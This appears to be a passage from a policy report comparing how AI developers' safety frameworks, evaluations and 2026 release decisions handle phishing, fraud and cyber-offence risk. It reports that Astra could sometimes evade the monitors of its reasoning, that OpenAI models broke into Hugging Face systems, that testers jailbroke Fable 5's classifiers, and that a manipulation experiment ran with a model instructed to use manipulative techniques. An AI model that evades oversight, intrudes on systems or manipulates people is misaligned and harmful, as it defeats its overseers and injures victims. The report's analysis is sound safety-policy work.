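The four rows in Anthropic's current table cover chemical and biological weapons (two rows), misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic probably removed the earlier cyber wording when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, since the change log for later versions does not mention its removal. Anthropic now reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability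 of global systems. It deals with other concerns through its usage policy and separate compliance documents, one of which has risk tiers for cyber-offence, according to Jackson and colleagues.

Anthropic has cyber safeguards, such as Fable 5's classifiers, even though its policy has no cyber threshold. It could therefore relax them without crossing any threshold in the policy.

Deception counts for little in these thresholds. If the test model's abilities were reversed, so that it wrote clumsy emails but could find and exploit serious zero-days in popular software, it would clearly reach OpenAI's High level and Meta's Cyber 2, and very probably Amazon's threshold.

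### Harmful manipulation as a separate category

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a separate risk. iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* that version 3.0 of the framework added a critical level for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". A phishing email briefly changes one person's behaviour. A campaign of 50,000 emails might count as systematic, but Google probably doesn't have company inboxes in mind as high stakes contexts.

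In April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked" levels for significant risks that fall short of critical. So far these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, automated AI research, and misalignment. Neither cyber-offence nor manipulation has a tracked level, although Google says it may add more. There is therefore no level for a model that helps fraudsters a good deal but doesn't threaten severe harm.

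OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines a severe risk as one that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

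Phishing meets some of these conditions. It is plausible, researchers can measure click rates, and tailored emails at three cents each are arguably net new. But it falls short on severity, because the losses the FBI recorded from business email compromise in 2024, about $2.8 billion, would have to grow about 70-fold to reach $200 billion. The FBI's figure omits unreported and most foreign losses, but including them would still leave a large gap.

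Another reason OpenAI gave for dropping persuasion was that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would rely on instead: its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Most of these measures concern politics. The framework mentions social engineering only under "Long-range Autonomy", a category for further research, where a model deceives people as one step in an attack it carries out without human direction.

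Manipulation returned in OpenAI's 2026 framework, again mainly as a political risk. The definition starts with the broad phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior", but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion or undermine democracy. The framework sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

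There is a good argument for that view, since an account's history can reveal a purpose that no test before release could. But monitoring doesn't replace testing. A company that doesn't know whether its new model deceives people twice as well as the last one can't judge whether its monitoring is still adequate.

The cyber thresholds mostly concern software, and the rules on manipulation mostly concern politics. Fraud, such as a message that persuades an accounts clerk to pay a false invoice, therefore fits neither well.

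### Many small frauds and one large incident

OpenAI's 2026 framework defines severe harm to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses "arising from a single incident". If criminals used a model to commit 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each, the victims would lose $1 billion in total, but each fraud would account for 0.001% of that amount.

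In symbols, if the individual losses are L₁, L₂, … Lₙ and the limit is T, the test is whether

max(L₁, …, Lₙ) > T

while the total harm is L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ. However large the total grows, the maximum can stay at $10,000.

Much depends on what counts as one incident, which the definition leaves open. Suppose that 200 gangs committed the frauds, with 500 victims each.

| What counts as an incident | Loss per incident | Share of $1 billion |
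|---|---|---|
| The theft from one victim | $10,000 | 0.001% |
| One gang's campaign | $5 million | 0.5% |
| Everything criminals did with the model | $1 billion | 100% |

The last reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "incident", and the middle one rarely brings a case up to the $1 billion limit. In the dating-app case, 25,000 victims would have had to lose $40,000 each to reach it. The attack on Sony reached at most a tenth of the limit. Losses from all the business email compromise that the FBI recorded in 2024 were nearly three times the limit, but the average loss per complaint was about 1/7,750 of it.

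OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't have this problem, because its definition of severe harm doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But its damage threshold is at least a hundred times higher. It would take 20 million frauds of $10,000 each to cause $200 billion in damage.

Single-incident tests have advantages. Investigators can more easily establish whether a model contributed to one large attack than to a general rise in crime. A sudden loss can also overwhelm banks, insurers and public services that could absorb the same amount over several years. A long series of small frauds, by contrast, leaves time to respond. If a company discovers a series of 100,000 frauds after the first 1,000, when victims have lost $10 million, it can try to prevent the rest.

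That last advantage depends on the developer still controlling the model and on someone noticing the pattern. Victims rarely know which model generated the message they received, and their complaints may be spread across dozens of police forces and banks.

A company could add a second test based on total losses in a year, which would count frauds that the single-incident test leaves out. This test would not be easy to meet. To add $1 billion a year, a model would have to raise recorded losses from business email compromise by about 36% beyond what attackers could cause with other tools. Measuring AI's share of the total is a bigger problem.

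### The Berkeley criticisms

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the companies' thresholds in January 2026. Several frameworks have changed since then, but most of the researchers' criticisms still apply.

They think companies pay too much attention to novel capabilities. An AI system that could take over a fully patched, well-defended network would do great damage, but they thought this unlikely at the time. Companies that focus on such events may overlook how AI changes the techniques attackers already use. An attack with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million a year, while a 5% rise in business email compromise that was certain to happen would cost about $140 million. A company might still prioritize the rare attack, because society may not recover easily from a $100 billion loss, but that doesn't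 justify leaving the common one out of the framework.

Rapid progress has weakened this criticism. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Companies were right to prepare for this capability. The criticism still holds for phishing, which is just as harmful when a model can also carry out more dramatic attacks.

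Another objection is that a threshold treats a model as dangerous above a line and safe below it. Suppose a company set the threshold at a 10% click rate and tested two models on 1,000 people each. If one scored 9.9% and the other 10.1%, the company could not tell which model had the higher true click rate, because each result would have a margin of error of nearly two percentage points. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability of harm instead.

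Companies allow for some of this uncertainty. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It did this with Astra in August, before concluding that the model was Critical. The Frontier Model Forum also advises companies to rely on several kinds of evidence, since a single test is rarely conclusive. Some threshold is hard to avoid, because a company must eventually decide whether to release a model.

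Vague wording is a more serious weakness. Many thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which each company can interpret as it likes. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members use these words, acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" means, which makes their thresholds hard to compare.

A few companies have used numbers in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues cite the coding company Magic, whose threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost to an expert attacker of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

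A numerical threshold isn't necessarily set at the right level. Assuming labour at $30 an hour, the small open-weight models in the German university experiment cut the cost of a personalised email more than a hundredfold. If Magic's tenfold threshold applied to phishing, models from 2024 would have easily crossed it, even though the human writer still got more than twice as many clicks as the models.

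Jackson and colleagues also object that most frameworks use a moving baseline, comparing a new model with existing AI models instead of with people or older tools. Companies have set fixed baselines for other risks. OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical threats uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example. None of the cyber thresholds in the table specifies a baseline year.

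Whether a model that can run phishing campaigns is restricted could depend on which other models it is compared with. Google DeepMind considers other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is a fair way to estimate marginal risk, but small open-weight models already write effective phishing emails, so the same reasoning would permit the release of almost any model that is only slightly better.

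Finally, many thresholds don't specify who is using the model. A model might help beginners run their first workable campaign but only save experienced criminals some time. A company that tested it with only one of these groups would misjudge the risk.

### The case for narrow thresholds

The companies' main defence is that frontier safety frameworks are meant for extreme risks, not every kind of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes broad agreement on two dangers. One is that a model could enable people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is that it could run whole attacks without human help, perhaps against many targets at once and faster than defenders can respond. All six companies in the table belong to the Forum, so its report is a good guide to their reasoning but not an independent assessment of it.

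The Forum advises companies to begin with the worst outcomes, using precedents such as the destructive NotPetya malware, and to work out which steps hold attackers back most, so that they can concentrate their safety work on those steps. Google DeepMind (2025) had already narrowed its definitions of critical levels on similar grounds, saying it wanted to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It said it would continue to apply safeguards before a model reached those levels.

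Phishing would also make a poor trigger for the strongest responses. OpenAI's response to a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If competent phishing were enough to trigger this, OpenAI would have had to stop work on nearly every capable model since 2024. The company would then either delay models that add almost nothing to what fraudsters can do or weaken its response until it had little effect, even for models that can break into power stations.

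Dual use is also a reason to avoid combining a low threshold with strict consequences. The Forum notes that the ability to find a software flaw helps defenders as well as attackers, and persuasive writing has even more legitimate uses. Such a threshold would therefore burden a very large number of honest users.

These are strong reasons not to halt or delay a release because of phishing alone, but they don't justify leaving phishing out of the framework altogether. Companies act against fraud in other ways, and OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms below the level of its framework. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what would make a company strengthen its safeguards against fraud, or whether it has done what it promised.

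A lower level with a milder response would avoid most of the problems. Google's tracked levels and Microsoft's Medium show that a framework can include risks that are less than catastrophic. At such a level, a company might have to measure how well a model deceives people, check the identity of customers who send messages in bulk, and expand its monitoring before release. It would not have to withhold the model from ordinary users.

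The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat help that is small for each attacker but could put defenders at a disadvantage when many novices receive it. Spearphishing fits that description better than most cyberattacks do. A threshold for it would have to combine how much a model helps one fraudster with how many fraudsters are likely to use it, and a company can measure only the first before release.

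## How social engineering is tested before release

To find out how much a model helps a fraudster, a developer would need some people to act as attackers and others to receive their messages. Half of the attackers would use the model and half would use ordinary tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring such uplift in experiments with human subjects, which it says current safety evaluations rarely do.

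Companies test hacking skill in detail. They test deception less often, and usually on simulated people or on subjects other than phishing.

### What a full test would take

Let p₀ be the share of targets that attackers deceive with ordinary tools, and p₁ the share they deceive with the model. The uplift is p₁ − p₀. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

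n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

targets. If the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, about 200 people per group are enough. If it raises the rate from 10% to 12%, the developer needs about 3,800 per group, or roughly as many people in total as the whole German university experiment. A company can therefore detect a large jump fairly cheaply, but would struggle to detect the small steps between one model and the next.

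The test would also have to continue past the first message, because much fraud depends on the replies. It should use a version of the model without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only". Otherwise, refusals could hide an ability that an attacker might still use through a jailbreak.

### Why hacking is easier to test

In a common hacking test called "capture the flag", the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. A program checks whether the text is correct, so a company can run thousands of attempts without harming anyone. Deception has no equivalent check, because it succeeds only if a person believes something false.

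Companies have less reason to test how well models can deceive people if their thresholds, like OpenAI's Critical level for cyber-offence, don't mention deception. The Frontier Model Forum suggests linking each threat to specific tests, but its example is SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix software bugs. The Forum considers it an open question how test results translate into risk.

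Researchers can rate phishing messages instead of testing them on people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* scores emails on eight qualities that earlier research linked to successful phishing, including personalisation, natural language and emotional manipulation. This is cheap and harms nobody, but it works only if those qualities predict whether people fall for a message.

### Simulated victims

Another way to test a model without deceiving people is to have a language model play the victim. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did this with its Llama 3 models. A language model invented victims with occupations, interests and cultural backgrounds. The model under test then talked to a simulated victim and tried to build rapport and get the victim to, for example, install harmful software or reveal company secrets. An AI judge scored 250 test cases for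 each model.

Four people also graded ten cases per model without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, 1.53. Meta concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to add risk beyond that of AI models already available, which is a judgement about marginal risk.

The AI judge's scores correlated strongly with human graders' scores (r = 0.89). This supports using the judge in place of human graders, but it doesn't show that the models would deceive real people, because the humans were also grading conversations with simulated victims. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these victims may not behave like real people. If the simulated victims were equally gullible with every model, the ranking of the models could still be right even if the success rates were a poor guide to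 how often real people would be deceived.

Meta had novices and experts attempt hacking challenges with Llama 3 405B as an assistant, and the model did not significantly improve their completion rates compared with having a search engine. Meta ran no equivalent test of whether the model made novices better at phishing.

OpenAI reported results from simpler games between models in its system cards for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, and several later models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get another model to donate money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret word. A computer can score these games, but how models rank can depend on the score chosen. In a hypothetical test of 100 games per model, a model that gets $2 in 60 games succeeds six times as often as one that gets $50 in 10 games, but collects $120 instead of $500.

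In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran an influence campaign against simulated targets. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The helpful-only version scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, so the test did not establish whether the model had crossed the threshold. The targets weren't human, and the test appeared saturated, with scores already so high that it could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones.

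### Experiments with people

The largest of these tests with human participants comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden aim, such as getting them to prefer a riskier investment fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in about half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest.

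Participants then gave their views again and decided whether to act on them, for instance by staking a small bonus on their investment choice. The model was most effective in finance, where it changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to stake money. It was less effective on public policy and least effective on health. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States. A company that tests persuasion on one subject in one country therefore learns little about how the model would do on other subjects or in other countries.

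In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in people's views, but may not have caused them. Rating phishing emails by how emotionally manipulative they are may therefore not show which ones would be more successful.

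The researchers also generated conversations with simulated participants, and manipulative techniques were more common in these than in the real ones. They think this is probably because real and simulated people converse differently. A simulated victim may therefore change what the attacking model does as well as whether it succeeds.

The finance experiment comes fairly close to an investment scam, but it did not test phishing. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, whereas phishing usually depends on the target believing that a particular person or institution sent the message. Akbulut and colleagues also did not test how well models write deceptive messages for someone else, which is how a spearphisher would use them.

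Ethics limits how realistic such experiments can be. The researchers could not cause real losses, so they invented the funds, offered small bonuses and explained the deception afterwards. Someone who risks a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice might not send a stranger $10,000. The researchers leave the study of highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, although those people may have the most to lose from fraud.

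### What governments and the 2026 system cards cover

Government institutes have the same difficulty. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists tests by the UK's AI Security Institute of hacking ability, alignment and resistance to jailbreaks. The institute's researchers have also studied persuasion, mainly in politics. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how many facts it gave than on personalisation or the model's size. This finding may not apply to spearphishing, where personal details make the sender believable and the attacker may not need to argue for anything.

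Neither the June nor the September card has a section on phishing or social engineering. The company's own cyber capability tests in both cards cover finding and exploiting software flaws. The closest named test in each card covers influence campaigns, though broader tests, such as those of malicious computer use, could include phishing cases.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. In its shorter safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when working as an agent. This result measures the model's willingness to help, and a model can refuse more often while becoming better at deception when it does comply. Google published its first results from the manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and Akbulut and colleagues gave a fuller account in March 2026.

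These results all measure abilities related to phishing, not how often it succeeds, so a company that wanted to enforce a threshold for social engineering would have to estimate the success rate.

### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues propose making that estimate with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node is a variable that can be in one of several states, and arrows show which variables affect which others. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the rest.

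The nodes for phishing include the credibility of the lure (the message meant to deceive the target), the attacker's profile, how often defences detect attacks and how quickly defenders adapt. In the illustration, the final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

A small version needs only three nodes: whether the lure is credible, whether a filter catches it, and whether the recipient acts on it. The numbers here are invented. Recipients act on 20% of the credible lures that reach them and 4% of the weak ones, and never on a message that the filter has caught. If l is the share of lures that are credible and d is the share of messages that the filter catches, the chance that a recipient acts is

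P = (1 − d) × [0.20 × l + 0.04 × (1 − l)]

| Case | Credible lures | Caught by the filter | Recipients who act, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 48 |
| Better lures | 80% | 60% | 67 |
| Better detection | 50% | 80% | 24 |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 34 |

To find out which input matters most, the analyst changes each one by the same amount. From the starting point, raising the share of credible lures by ten percentage points adds about 6 victims per 1,000, while raising detection by ten points has about twice the effect, removing 12.

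With these numbers, the lure matters more when l and d add up to less than 75%, as they might when a clumsy attacker writes to a small firm with a poor filter. Better lures add more victims when detection is low, so a model that improves lures does the most extra damage to poorly protected organisations.

A single figure for uplift can mislead because uplift depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose a model lets anyone write credible lures 80% of the time. A novice who managed 20% without it would go from 29 victims per 1,000 to 67, while a professional who already managed 70% would go from 61 to 67. The model adds about six times as many victims for the novice as for the professional.

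If the new lures cut detection from 60% to 40%, about 101 recipients per 1,000 act on them, instead of 67. The higher rate lasts until defenders update their filters.

The example so far assumes that the filter catches weak and credible lures at the same rate, but credible lures may be harder to detect. If the filter catches 70% of weak lures and only 50% of credible ones, raising the share of credible lures from 50% to 80% increases the number of victims from 56 to 82 per 1,000, a larger rise than before. An arrow between the lure and filter nodes can represent this link in a network.

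The calculation also works backwards. In the version without that link, half of all lures are credible, but the chance that a lure was credible rises to 83% if the recipient acted on the message. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning and suggest using it to find which conditions would most likely lead to an intolerable outcome.

### Where the probabilities would come from

Jackson and colleagues would draw on tests of models, studies of employees, reports on criminal activity and expert opinion. They acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a test result into a probability. For example, they could not simply enter Llama 3's score of 2.62 out of 5 into the network as the share of lures that are credible.

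When data is scarce, an analyst can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a study of a certain size. If an expert expects 20% of people to click and the analyst gives this guess the weight of 50 people, it counts as 10 clicks out of 50. Adding the volunteer study's 14 clicks out of 26 raises the estimate to 32%, while adding the German experiment's 330 out of 3,310 instead lowers it to 10%. The result depends mostly on which study the analyst considers relevant, which the formula can't determine.

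Larger networks also need far more probabilities. The three-node example needed only four, apart from the zero for caught messages. A single node with four states, affected by three others with four states each, needs 192 (4³ × 3). Few of these would come from direct observation, because there is little data on attacks that used AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products.

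*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating for each the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Nine experts provided estimates for one scenario over two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts were used to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift from AI than the human experts did, and with more certainty, so they are a doubtful substitute when human experts are scarce.

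According to the risk models, current AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to help most at three stages of attack, including initial access, which is where MITRE places phishing. But the evidence about AI ability came from Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test hacking. A new AI model that was much better at deceiving people but no better at hacking would score no higher on them.

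Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the three-node example shows why. If experts' estimates of the chance that someone acts on a credible lure range from 10% to 40%, the baseline result ranges from 28 to 88 victims per 1,000. Better lures raised the result only from 48 to 67, so the experts' uncertainty is larger than the effect a developer would be trying to detect. If a company set its threshold at 60, its decision could depend on which expert's estimate it used.

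Murray and colleagues still favour publishing numerical estimates, because they show people exactly where they disagree more easily than words such as "significant" do. That is a good reason to build these networks, at least for comparing scenarios and deciding what to measure next. In the example, the most useful measurement would be how often people act on credible messages that reach them, but this would require sending convincing deceptive messages to people who had not been warned.

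## How companies decide on release

After testing a model, the company decides who can use it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and each kept some of that ability from the general public, citing concerns about hacking. A model whose only unusual skill was deceiving people would have faced few obstacles under the same procedures.

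### From test result to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as an outside evaluation.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each and the risk that remains.
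4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing the conditions of release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership, which appoints its members and chair, can reject its recommendations, and can decide without it. The group therefore cannot block a release by delaying. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and a reversal would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

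OpenAI's framework treats restricted access as a safeguard in its own right. To show that a model with a dangerous ability is safe to release, OpenAI can argue that people who would misuse it won't be able to get that ability out of the model, that monitoring will let the company stop them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. Trusted-access programmes rely on the last argument.

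Anthropic describes how it assesses a new model's risks in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Specialists document their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how the model changes the company's latest Risk Report, a public assessment of the danger from all its models. Anthropic decides separately who may use the model, but on that decision it writes only that "we decided", without naming a person or committee.

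Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical level only after a corporate governance body judged the case for its safety adequate. Outside experts can test the models and advise, and Anthropic (2026) promises an external review of its Risk Reports in some circumstances, but none of these procedures gives an outsider a veto over the company's decision.

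### Mythos Preview and the policy that did not require restriction

Five releases in 2026 show how the procedures worked in practice.

| Release | Who got the full cyber ability first | What other users got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Nothing |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Security firms, organisations and researchers vetted by OpenAI | The ordinary GPT-5.4 |
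| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Glasswing partners, as Mythos 5 | Fable 5, which passes cyber requests to an older model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Security professionals trusted by OpenAI | Astra with exploit work blocked |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced by 1 October | Defenders in Google's Fairwind Program | Nothing at first |

Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic was worried enough about the model's general abilities to hold a 24-hour review before staff could use an early version widely, which it had never done before. It then gave a small number of partners access for defensive work, rather than selling the model as usual or keeping it in-house. It reasoned that the skills that helped defenders would also speed up attacks if anyone could use them.

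Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That safety policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

A critic can read the footnote as an admission of failure, since a policy meant to manage dangerous models played no part in the most striking restriction Anthropic had ever imposed. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the policy covers only catastrophes, and that the company chose a narrower measure to address a narrower danger. This defence is fair but limited, because nobody could have predicted the restriction from the policy, and the policy would not have stopped Anthropic from selling the model.

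Anthropic published the rewritten policy on 24 February, the same day the first early version of Mythos Preview became available to its staff. The policy was therefore brand new when Anthropic first had a model that tested it. The timing doesn't show that the model prompted the rewrite, which must have taken some time to draft.

The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company broke one of the policy's remaining rules by publishing a discussion of the risks late. Anthropic must publish one when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The dispute is partly about when Mythos counted as deployed. A deadline tied to public announcements is easy to check, but outsiders learn little from it about models that a company has already given to partners.

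Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model in this way. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to GPT-2 as a precedent but thinks the cases differ. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what cheap machine-written text would do. Mythos Preview posed a specific danger, since anyone with a credit card could have used it to obtain ways into most of the world's software. OpenAI listed phishing among its concerns in 2019, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason for its decision.

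### OpenAI's wider circle of trusted users

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members get fewer refusals when they use OpenAI's existing models for security work. Those in the highest tiers can also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

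GPT-5.4 had reached OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough to offer the ordinary version broadly, but that a more permissive version needed tighter control. It first offered the permissive version to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that they might not be able to use it under arrangements that leave OpenAI no record of their requests. In June, OpenAI made the successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, even more permissive, again only for vetted users, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

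Anthropic had handpicked its partners. OpenAI objected to this in principle, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate them. In practice the two companies differed less, because OpenAI also first released its most permissive model to a limited group.

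Giving more users access to a model helps more defenders but also admits more people who might misuse it. If one approved user in 1,000 has bad intentions, a programme with 50 users has about a 5% chance of including at least one such person, while a programme with 5,000 will include about five. The larger programme may still be better, since it equips a hundred times as many defenders, but only if monitoring catches the malicious users before they do much damage.

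OpenAI's announcement is about software flaws and malware and does not mention phishing, but one of its arguments applies equally to phishing. OpenAI wrote that people were already getting stronger results out of existing models, so "safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold".

### One model in two versions

By June, Anthropic had a successor to Mythos Preview and a new set of classifiers. It chose to release the model at once rather than continue restricting the whole model or wait until the classifiers made fewer mistakes. Anthropic said its priority was a safe release as soon as possible, even with classifiers that blocked too much. The public got the model as Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got it as Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

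Software exploitation was again the deciding factor. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, in a simplified setting without some of the browser's defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale. Since Fable 5's classifiers pass cyber requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 added nothing to what attackers could already do with Opus 4.8. Anthropic was therefore judging marginal risk, using its own earlier product as the baseline.

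The conclusion depends on how well the classifiers resist jailbreaks. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They succeeded on two individual tasks and found no method that worked generally. Within hours, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. Anthropic released the model while that testing was still going on. It expected to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they operated at scale, but not to prevent every jailbreak.

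These safeguards, too, went beyond what Anthropic's rules required. A separate compliance document sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. Mythos 5 fell into the lower tier, for models that give meaningful help with known techniques but still need people to complete large operations. A model that was good at phishing and poor at finding software flaws could plausibly be in the same tier. The tier therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic built special safeguards for exploitation, which covered phishing only in the case of emails that deliver malware.

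Soon after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both versions because of a US export-control order, and it later restored them.

### Astra's delay and release

OpenAI's framework did require action on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unfinished model had Critical cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's use of software tools for dangerous actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily and may have been the first leading developer to commit to slowing its own model over cyber risk.

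OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

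It is debatable whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. OpenAI stopped some work and let the rest continue under the new controls. That satisfies the rule on halting development at the Critical level only if the new controls are adequate, and OpenAI decides whether they are. In 2025, OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update was still pending in August 2026.

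OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for trusted users got access first, and paying customers and software developers were due to follow within days. The general version refuses advanced tasks such as looking for exploits, Fast Company Middle East reports, and its checks can also interrupt legitimate work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that this version still helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security.

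OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) justifies the release of Astra by citing stronger safeguards. Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, and OpenAI can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as risky. The company released Astra knowing that it could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to. Fraud played no part in the Critical rating or the delay.

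### Gemini 4 Argon

In July, Google had already limited a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners. The model specialises in finding software flaws, and Security Affairs' *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* explains that Google restricted it so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

Google took a similar approach to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google withheld Argon from the public to prevent misuse by hackers and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that safely releasing abilities like Argon's "requires a phased approach". The first users got access through the Fairwind Program, which is limited to defence and research and requires background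 checks on its members, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

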